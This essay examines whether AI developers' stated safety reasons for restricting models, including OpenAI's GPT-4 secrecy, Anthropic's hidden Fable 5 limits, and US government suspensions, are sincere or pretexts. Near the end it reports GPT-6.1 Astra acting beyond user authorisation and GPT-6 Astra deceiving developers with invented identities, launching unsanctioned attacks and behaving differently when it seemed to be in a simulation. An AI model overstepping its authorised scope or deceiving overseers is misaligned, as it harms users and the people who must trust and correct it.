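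The term also doesn't fit a developer whose concern is sincere but also profitable. A pharmacy that locks up its opioids for safety also loses fewer of them to theft, and that benefit doesn't make its safety reason false. Self-deception is harder to classify. Executives whose company gains from a frightening test result may examine it less sceptically than they would a result that reduced sales. They would then believe what they announced, and their private emails would be consistent with it, even though the prospect of profit had influenced their belief.

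### Signs of pretext

Without internal records, outsiders have to rely on signs of dishonesty, all of which honest developers can show too. One sign is that a developer gives the public one reason and its investors or customers another. This can happen honestly because investors want to know what a model costs to run and security researchers want to know what it can break into, so each group may get a true answer that the other never hears. The difference is more suspicious if the answers conflict, for example if Halden told the public that its model was dangerous and told investors that it was harmless.

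A rival's release may change the risk of releasing a similar model, because withholding it protects fewer people once criminals can get an equally capable one elsewhere. But critics also become suspicious when a developer's worries fade soon after such a release. Checking whether the rival's model really had the dangerous ability, and whether the developer had said beforehand that it would reconsider if a rival released such a model, can help show whether the change was justified. OpenAI reported that it kept to its schedule for GPT-2 despite releases of larger models elsewhere, which counts in its favour, though it had no product to protect at the time.

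A vague reason is hard to refute, so it is useful to a developer with something to hide. But a careful developer might also be vague, because details would show attackers where to look or because its staff are still unsure what the model can do.

It is just as ambiguous when a developer gives no condition for ending a restriction. OpenAI at first gave none for GPT-2 but still released the full model within the year. A developer may also state one condition and leave out another, as Anthropic did with the cost of Mythos Preview.

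A sign of dishonesty is stronger evidence when dishonest developers show it much more often than honest ones do. Almost every developer is vague at times, so vagueness is weak evidence. Developers less often explain the same decision twice in one week and give its reasons different weights, as OpenAI did in March 2023.

### The secrecy around GPT-4

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 to paying customers but withheld most of the information about how it built the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains test results and a long discussion of risks. It gives no details of the model's size and design, the hardware, the computing power, how OpenAI assembled the training data, or the training method. The company attributed these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models such as GPT-4.

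Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, told journalists that competition was a bigger reason for the company's secrecy than safety. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*, reports him saying that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that safety would be a reason in the future, as models became more capable. In Vincent's interview for The Verge, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Sutskever said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

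OpenAI's report itself named competition, and named it first, so safety was not simply a pretext. Sutskever's answers do suggest that the report mildly exaggerated the safety reason. A reader would have supposed that the dangers of GPT-4 counted about as much as competition, whereas Sutskever was thinking mainly of later models. An innocent explanation is that the report covers the matter in one sentence and the interviewers asked him to expand on it. He also ranked the reasons the same way in both interviews, so he does not seem to have been tailoring his answer to the outlet.

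The sentence in the report is also vague because it covers at least five kinds of information without matching them to reasons. A description of the training method might help a reckless group build a similar model, so both reasons could apply to it. A figure for OpenAI's hardware would interest a rival, but it is harder to see what harm anyone could do with it, unless OpenAI feared that any such detail would speed up the race to build stronger models.

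Some people suspected that OpenAI was also keeping its training data secret to avoid legal liability, a reason it had not given. Developers train language models on text from the web, much of it probably under copyright, and artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing companies that made image generators. When Vincent asked whether liability was one reason, Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data included no pirated material. His silence is consistent with a hidden legal motive, but executives often avoid such questions when their industry is being sued, whatever the answer would be.

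OpenAI set no date for ending the secrecy. It planned to share further technical details with additional third parties, whom it did not name, and get their advice on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Sutskever told Vincent that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. If he was right and competition continued, both of his reasons for secrecy would apply indefinitely.

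These interviews are an unusually clear case of a developer's leader openly putting a commercial reason first, so critics could dispute the decision without guessing at the motive. William Falcon, the chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, said that OpenAI had "every right to do that as a company". But he thought it set a bad precedent, because outside researchers could not suggest remedies for a model they knew so little about. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI argued that people need to know what went into a model to judge where it will fail. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but did not want individual companies to make such decisions alone. Sutskever saw "merit" in the argument that open models help people develop safeguards.

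### The 2016 email and the 2026 trial

Sutskever also told Vincent why OpenAI had given up its early openness, saying "Flat out, we were wrong." An older email suggests that he had expected from the start to give it up. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, he wrote to his co-founders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman about an article on the dangers of open AI research. He said it would "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup".

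OpenAI (2024) released the email exchange in a blog post responding to Musk's lawsuit, to show that he had never understood its mission as a promise to open-source everything. In the body of the post, OpenAI left out the end of Sutskever's sentence, where he called sharing everything "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". OpenAI also posted copies of the emails, so VentureBeat could quote the missing words.

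The email is good evidence against one form of the pretext charge, that OpenAI invented a safety case for secrecy once it had something to sell, because Sutskever was making that case privately seven years before GPT-4. But he also gave a practical reason for the early openness, hiring, that was not part of the public promise to "freely collaborate" that Vincent quotes. The founders do not seem to have treated the possibility of later secrecy as confidential. In another released email, from March 2016, Brockman drafted a reply to a Wired fact-checker conceding that OpenAI might not always share dangerous technology immediately. Sutskever's "we were wrong" is also compatible with his email if he meant that OpenAI had promised too much or stayed open too long.

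Musk's suit went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he claimed that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and created a business to enrich themselves. The trial added sworn testimony about honesty inside OpenAI, but little about why the company had become secretive. Lopatto and Robertson (2026) reported in The Verge's live coverage that the judge had excluded what she called "issues of catastrophe or extinction". This left little room to examine how sincerely anyone feared such outcomes.

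OpenAI's lawyer questioned Musk about his "yup", and asked whether his own AI company, xAI, had open-sourced the advanced versions of its model Grok. "No, but it will," said Musk. In 2023 Musk had signed a letter that called, on safety grounds, for a pause in developing giant AI models, and he incorporated xAI shortly afterwards. The lawyer asked why he had not disclosed his plan for the company, and Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter". He may have believed what the letter said, but its readers would have wanted to know that one signatory was about to compete with the companies he was asking to pause.

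Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the testimony closest to a release decision. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the company's deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said no (Futurism, *Under Oath*). Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for OpenAI's board of directors of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*).

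If Murati is right, executives can give one another false reasons. Someone who believes such a reason can sincerely repeat it in public, so a spokesperson's sincerity is only limited evidence of the company's motive. But Murati and Sutskever were describing how Altman treated his colleagues and the board, not the reasons OpenAI gave the public for its secrecy about GPT-4.

The verdict did not settle the question of motive either. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint.

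### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

OpenAI's critics in 2023 knew what the company was withholding, but the people affected by Anthropic's limit on frontier AI work in Claude Fable 5 could not see it. Users who asked about cyberattacks or biology got a notice that an older model was answering. Users who wanted help building frontier language models got no notice. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) instead describes "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that were "not visible to the user".

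Anthropic had disclosed the measure in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, and people reacted angrily within hours of the launch. Such a disclosure is enough for specialists who read system cards closely, but it does little to help an engineer who gets a poor answer and cannot tell whether the model could do no better or Anthropic had weakened it.

The company expected the measure to affect very little traffic, but the burden would fall on people doing one kind of work. They could not report errors they had no way to notice. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, complained that researchers applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

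A developer can make a reasonable safety argument for hiding such a limit, because a visible refusal shows determined users which requests set off the filter, so they can rephrase them and try again. Anthropic seems to have had these users in mind, since it defended the measure as a way to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". But secrecy would equally suit a company that wanted to hold back its competitors while still charging them for the model.

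Several critics suspected commercial motives. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research. He argued that the frontier would therefore advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow.

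Howard's objection is more fundamental, because he questions whether the restriction serves its stated purpose. If faster AI research is dangerous, exempting Anthropic makes sense only if Anthropic is safer than everyone else. The company had said something close to this in the system card. The Decoder's *Anthropic admits "wrong tradeoff" after invisibly throttling rival AI researchers* quotes Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, who took the message to be "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research." A company that sincerely believed this would impose the same limit as one that merely wanted to stay ahead, so no one can tell from the limit alone which kind of company Anthropic is.

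Anthropic gave up the secrecy within about a day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, and apologised. The company warned that it might wrongly flag more harmless requests while it refined its classifiers. Its quick reversal implied that the secrecy had not been essential to safety. Anthropic kept the restriction, though, so it had corrected the omission without answering Howard. Developers had made a similar complaint earlier in the year, when they accused Anthropic of quietly making changes that worsened its programming tool, Claude Code.

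### Stronger models inside the companies

A developer that never announces a model may never have to explain why it is withholding it. In November 2026, the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

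Outsiders had already seen some of what unreleased models could do. A mathematician at Anthropic had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years, with help from an unreleased research version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped generate proofs for hundreds of other problems. Unreleased models had also caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the breach at Hugging Face.

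Companies in every industry keep quiet about unfinished products, and a model still in testing has not yet been withheld. Silence becomes an omission when the developer has decided not to release a finished model, or has used it internally for months while the public assumes that the best model is the one on sale. Mills's sources described a continuing debate, so some of the models may not have reached that point.

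A developer might have good reasons to say nothing even then. Describing a model's abilities shows thieves what is worth stealing and rivals what is possible. But silence can also hide a commercial advantage. A company that uses its strongest model only internally gives up sales but gains a research tool that no competitor can use, so Howard's complaint about Fable 5 would apply even more strongly.

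Critics of Mythos Preview had suspected Anthropic of restricting the model partly for profit while citing safety. The employees who spoke to Mills feared instead that executives would put profit over safety and release models they ought to hold back. Employees with this fear have more reason than their colleagues to talk to a reporter, so the article may overstate how widely staff share it.

In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Anthropic's answer is more informative because the company cited something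 it had already done and conceded that restricting public access leaves much of the danger in place.

In the replies Mills quotes, neither company identified a model it was withholding or gave a reason for withholding one. Their leaders had issued general warnings. Anthropic's alignment lead, for example, posted in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Outsiders cannot test a general warning against a particular model. Both companies have been more specific before. Anthropic published a full system card for Mythos Preview while withholding the model from the public, and OpenAI's head of safety systems explained what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra.

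## Restrictions requested or ordered by a government

When a company restricts a model on its own initiative, someone inside the company knows why. If a government asked for the restriction, though, the developer may not know the officials' full reason, may disagree with it, or may not be free to repeat it. The developer can truthfully say that officials wanted the restriction, but this explains only why it complied.

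Suppose an official asks Halden, the invented company, to cut off ten of its thirty banks because of a threat to national security, without giving details. Halden announces that it has done so at the government's request. The announcement is true, and Halden complied to stay on good terms with the government. But the justification depends on a threat that nobody has described to Halden. Outsiders now need explanations from both the government and the company, and each can refer questions to the other. Officials can also have mixed motives, such as fear of the model and dislike of the company.

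### Requests, pressure and orders

A request is voluntary if the developer can refuse it without penalty. It is backed by pressure if the developer has reason to think it will lose something, such as a government contract, by refusing. An order is binding if the law punishes disobedience.

These differences affect what outsiders can learn from a developer's compliance. If a company freely agrees to a restriction, it probably saw some merit in it. If it agrees under pressure, it may only have feared the consequences of refusing, and if it obeys an order, outsiders learn almost nothing about its view of the danger. But a voluntary request and a pressured one can have the same wording, because officials seldom put threats in writing. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House publicly urged Meta in June 2026 to join a voluntary programme of model reviews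 that OpenAI, Google and others had already joined. Meta was still legally free to refuse, but it would have had to do so publicly.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity three weeks earlier. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

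The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could ask the government whether a model was covered, give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and work with it to choose those partners. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, points out that the public may wait longer than a month, because the partners get the model first. It also notes that the government is a significant customer of many AI companies, so participation may not be entirely voluntary.

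The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the administration's approach as working "hand-in-hand with American industry". The agencies were still designing the framework when the government intervened in the release of two companies' models.

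### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and the less guarded Mythos 5 on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government several times before the launch that Fable 5 was coming and had heard no objection. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning.

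The government moved from a request to an order within a day. On the morning of 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to Axios' source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without describing the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that made the restriction binding. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

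The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The company later explained that it disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), citing Bloomberg's account of the text, reported that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and applied "until further notice". Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

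He did cite legal authority, but it fitted the order poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company confidentially that it now needs an export licence. The regulation cited in the letter covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered all foreigners and did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Lawyers also disputed whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal basis plausible but the facts unclear.

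The mismatch is only weak evidence that officials were hiding their real purpose. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the order probably covered all foreign nationals because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. If so, the law the government cited reveals little about why it wanted to act quickly.

Anthropic publicly disagreed the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic could therefore give the reason only as its "understanding" that the government believed someone had found a bypass. It said that the technique was narrow and that other public models could produce the same results. It argued that recalling models on such grounds would halt nearly all new releases across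 the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who sided with the government, said that a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious bypass, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

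In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the government's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also confirmed there had been no interagency review, which he said such letters do not require. The government has not published the evaluation, which would be the best evidence for its case. Katie Moussouris, who heads the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with it. Her opinion was based on the evidence, but Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a reviewer chosen by both sides.

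Some observers suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the new order. His reaction shows that people already hostile to Anthropic welcomed the order, but not that they caused it. The government's request to OpenAI later that month is some evidence against a grudge, because OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon and still had to limit its model.

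### How access returned

The government lifted the restriction in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick's second letter cited "significant progress" and appropriate safeguards. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that the letter also said, without giving details, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on releases. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

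On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his explanation, which referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The word "now" suggests that something had changed, but he did not say what. Anthropic gave more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often. It also promised the government early access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research, and said it would work towards a common industry standard.

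Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks. Anthropic also resumed its own limits on the model's use. Until 7 July, subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly limits on Fable 5, and after that they had to buy credits to use it.

Anthropic did not retract its criticism. It still said the bypass had exposed no dangerous ability unique to its models, and reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could match the most serious result. But it now called the outcome a "constructive resolution". Bove noted that Anthropic relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so open conflict with the administration could be expensive. Anthropic therefore had more to lose by making its 12 June statement, which makes that statement better evidence of what the company thought. The new classifier doesn't show who was right,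 because Anthropic needed to satisfy the government whether or not the danger was serious.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked it to limit the model to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. On 26 June OpenAI began what it called a limited preview for about 20 companies.

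OpenAI described the arrangement differently to the public and to its staff. In its post *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said it was acting at the government's request and starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The day before, according to The Information, chief executive Sam Altman had told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Under the arrangement described in the memo, the government could turn customers away, but a reader of the post could think that OpenAI had chosen the partners itself and only told the government who they were.

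OpenAI disclosed this to reporters. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported the company's explanation that it shared names and the government gave feedback, and that the first users had government approval. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* added that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer. On other points, the public post and the staff memo agreed. In both, OpenAI said that it disliked the arrangement as a long-term model and that complying was the best route to a wide release.

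OpenAI did not name the partners, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* and Park, in *The Federal Gate*, point out. It also did not explain in its post how it had picked candidates, what standard officials applied, or whether they had rejected anyone. Early access to a strong model is commercially valuable, so rivals of the chosen companies had good reason to want this information.

The post also gave a second reason for caution. OpenAI said the model did not reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework, but that benchmarks could not capture every possible use, and that this uncertainty was a reason for "stronger safeguards and a phased release". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request* relays a Politico report that OpenAI had not originally planned to restrict the model, although the post makes it sound as if OpenAI would have done so without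 the request. If Politico is right, the request was decisive, and OpenAI's own caution explains the safeguards better than it explains the limit of 20 companies. OpenAI was more precise about a different limit in the same post, saying that a faster version of the model, due in July, would go to only some customers at first while the company added capacity.

The request to OpenAI was probably backed by pressure, even if no official threatened the company. OpenAI described the request as voluntary, and it had been discussing the model with the White House since before the order against Anthropic. But it received the request less than two weeks after the government had forced its main rival's best models offline. One person told Axios that the Anthropic order was a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not defy the White House. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now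 knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. The day before, Axios's *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official's statement summarises the executive order fairly but is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo. OpenAI and the government each attributed the restriction to the other, so neither has accepted responsibility for it.

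### The security case for saying less

Officials and developers have good reasons to keep some details private. Describing a bypass before anyone has fixed it helps others repeat it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) observes that criminals could use the government's detailed benchmarks for cyberattacks as a roadmap for improving their own systems. Spies might also use a list of partners with early access to choose whose accounts to steal.

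These arguments support keeping methods secret, often only temporarily. Anthropic published its account of the bypass once the new classifier was in place, in keeping with responsible disclosure. The arguments are much weaker reasons for hiding which office made a request or whether the company could have refused it.

The government has also kept the framework itself secret. It finished the framework in August but decided to share it only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reported that even those companies were essentially relying on memory. Details leaked to Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August suggest that the framework covers only closed models and doesn't clearly define a national security risk. It also limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, so a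 restriction could begin and end before the public knew that the model existed.

Criticism came from across the political spectrum. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework "voluntary" in name only, and Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, also criticised the secrecy. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the framework favours the large companies that have seen the rules. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Officials had told the government's testing centre to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

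### What a clear statement would contain

A developer can explain a government restriction without revealing anything about a bypass or a classified test. Readers need to know who asked, on what authority, whether the request was binding, whether the developer agrees, and when the restriction will end. The table compares the two companies' first public statements on these points.

| | Anthropic, 12 June | OpenAI, 26 June |
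|---|---|---|
| Who asked | "The US government"; no department named | "The U.S. government"; no office named |
| Authority | An export-control directive under unspecified "national security authorities" | None named |
| Binding? | Yes | Described only as a request |
| Does the developer agree? | No, and it gave its reasons | It complied, but opposed the process as a long-term default |
| When it ends | No date or condition | "In the coming weeks"; no condition |

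Anthropic was clearer about whether it was compelled and whether it disagreed, and OpenAI was clearer about timing. Neither gave a condition for ending the restriction, and Anthropic probably could not have, because Lutnick did not specify one in his letter. The government has to provide some of the answers. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked which laws he relied on, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily, what would lead him to lift the restriction, and who would decide. They also offered to discuss the matter in a classified meeting, so that he could give Congress evidence he could not publish.

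A developer that cannot repeat the government's reason can still tell readers whether it knows the reason. For example, it can state that officials explained their concern but asked it not to share the explanation, or that they have not explained their concern. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received no specifics in writing. OpenAI did not say in its post whether officials had given it a reason.

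## Evidence that lets outsiders check a safety reason

Readers may be unable to test a developer's own reason for a restriction. For example, they can't check the bare claim that a model is too dangerous to release, because it leaves out what the danger is, how anyone measured it and how the restriction would reduce it.

### The parts of a checkable reason

A developer can make a safety reason checkable by stating five things: the harm it fears, the test result that suggests the model could cause it, the threshold it applied to that result, why this particular restriction reduces the harm, and the condition for ending the restriction. Halden, the invented company that lets only thirty banks use its model for finding security flaws, might state them like this.

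| Part | Halden's statement | How an outsider could challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Criminals would break into banks' payment systems | Show that criminals can already do so easily |
| Test result | The model broke into 14 of 20 copies of real payment systems; the best free tool broke into 2 | Repeat the test |
| Threshold | Before the test, Halden had decided to restrict any model that broke into more than 5 | Check the date of the policy, or argue for another number |
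| Why this restriction helps | The banks can repair their systems before criminals get a similar tool | Show that the banks are repairing nothing, or that a rival already sells an equal model |
| Exit condition | General release after six months, or sooner if all thirty banks finish their repairs | See whether Halden keeps to it |

A safety reason can fail at any of these points, though critics tend to concentrate on the test result. If thieves have already copied Halden's model, the restriction achieves nothing, however alarming the test result. The threshold is the easiest part to leave out, but without one, a company can wait until it has seen its results to decide whether they are alarming.

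All five statements could be true even if Halden's directors restricted the model only because they were short of servers. A sincere developer and a cynical one would get the same score on the same test, so outsiders can't use the score to tell them apart.

Evidence of this kind can still count against a claimed motive. If Halden ran its test a week after the directors decided, the result can't have been their reason. If an earlier model did just as badly on the test and Halden sold it to everyone, the directors need to explain what changed. Developers therefore help their critics, and often help themselves, when they date their tests and run the same ones on successive models.

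### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI named the faults that had led it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but gave outsiders little they could use to check them. *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, telling *The Wall Street Journal* that the model had regressed in two areas. It did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. It also had a problem with "scope authorization". It would push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

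*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report by Beaumont (2026), adds Jain's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. This plausibly explains the fault, since a more persistent model has more opportunities to bypass restrictions.

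OpenAI outlined the harm, disclosed that the model had scored worse on tests, and identified the model it had used for comparison. It did not disclose how much worse the scores were or what threshold it had applied. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected scientists' comments the next day. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford observed that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. He interpreted the terms to mean that being asked to achieve a goal doesn't give a model permission to do anything that might help. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the information released so far did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

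Baronchelli and Barez both approved of the decision. Baronchelli compared OpenAI to a carmaker that knows its brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone would debate the decision. The comparison is only partly fair, because such a carmaker could say how often the brakes fail. Barez wanted independent oversight of such decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may not fix the cause, so OpenAI would need evidence of improvement outside those tests. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was less enthusiastic, calling the decision one small step and arguing for enforceable rules led by governments.

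OpenAI publishes much more about the models it sells than about the one it withheld. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, in which the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covered GPT-6.1 Terra, a sibling of the withheld model, with sections on whether it respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. OpenAI therefore had tests for this kind of behaviour and a format for reporting them. But it publishes these documents on a site for "deployed AI systems", which has no obvious place for a model it decides not to deploy. A developer can publish a full system card for a withheld model, as Anthropic did in April.

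A system card would have left some questions open. According to Fortune (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy thought the card for GPT-6 Astra did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run its tests.

The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is also less informative than it sounds, because outsiders had reason to doubt how well that model behaved. OpenAI had described it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But on the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a less favourable result. Jackson reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects.

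The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes its conduct harder to interpret. Robert Kirk, who leads the AISI team responsible, still found the conduct concerning, partly because the model also attacked targets it had said were real. OpenAI and AISI used different tests, so both findings may be accurate. But a reader who learns only that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra can't tell what standard it fell short of, or by how much.

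### A delay or a cancellation

News outlets disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. Beaumont wrote that the company was "delaying" the model. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cited *The New York Times* as reporting that OpenAI had scrapped the release. Hale's (2026) headline was *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, but the summary below it said that the model "likely faces delays".

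The difference between a delayed model and a scrapped one matters for the exit condition, because only the delayed model comes out once the developer has fixed it. Jackson reports that OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model, the underlying system that later training shapes into a product, for future versions of GPT-6. Both descriptions were therefore partly right, since OpenAI had given up the October launch but kept most of the work. It could have avoided the confusion by stating what a successor would have to achieve before release.

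Sceptics could also point to the timing. The story appeared on 28 September, the day before OpenAI's developer conference, DevDay, and a meeting at which AI executives were due to see President Trump under pressure over the abuse of their models. Reece presumed that OpenAI had coordinated the article to prepare developers for a conference without the new model. OpenAI did have a cheaper model from the same generation to offer them, which Wheatley (2026) covered on 29 September in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*. Sceptics could argue that the cheaper model made GPT-6.1 Astra commercially unnecessary and that safety was a flattering reason to drop it.

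Some evidence counts against that argument. According to Gangwar, GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, so it would have offered customers something new. Jackson expected critics to call the announcement a publicity stunt and replied that investors had lately been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Some users were also promising to switch to Anthropic.

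The timing is better evidence about the announcement than about the decision to change the plan. A company that had planned an October launch would have had to tell developers something at a conference on 29 September, whatever its reason for the change. Outsiders would need the dates of the test results and the decision to learn whether the results came first.

### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

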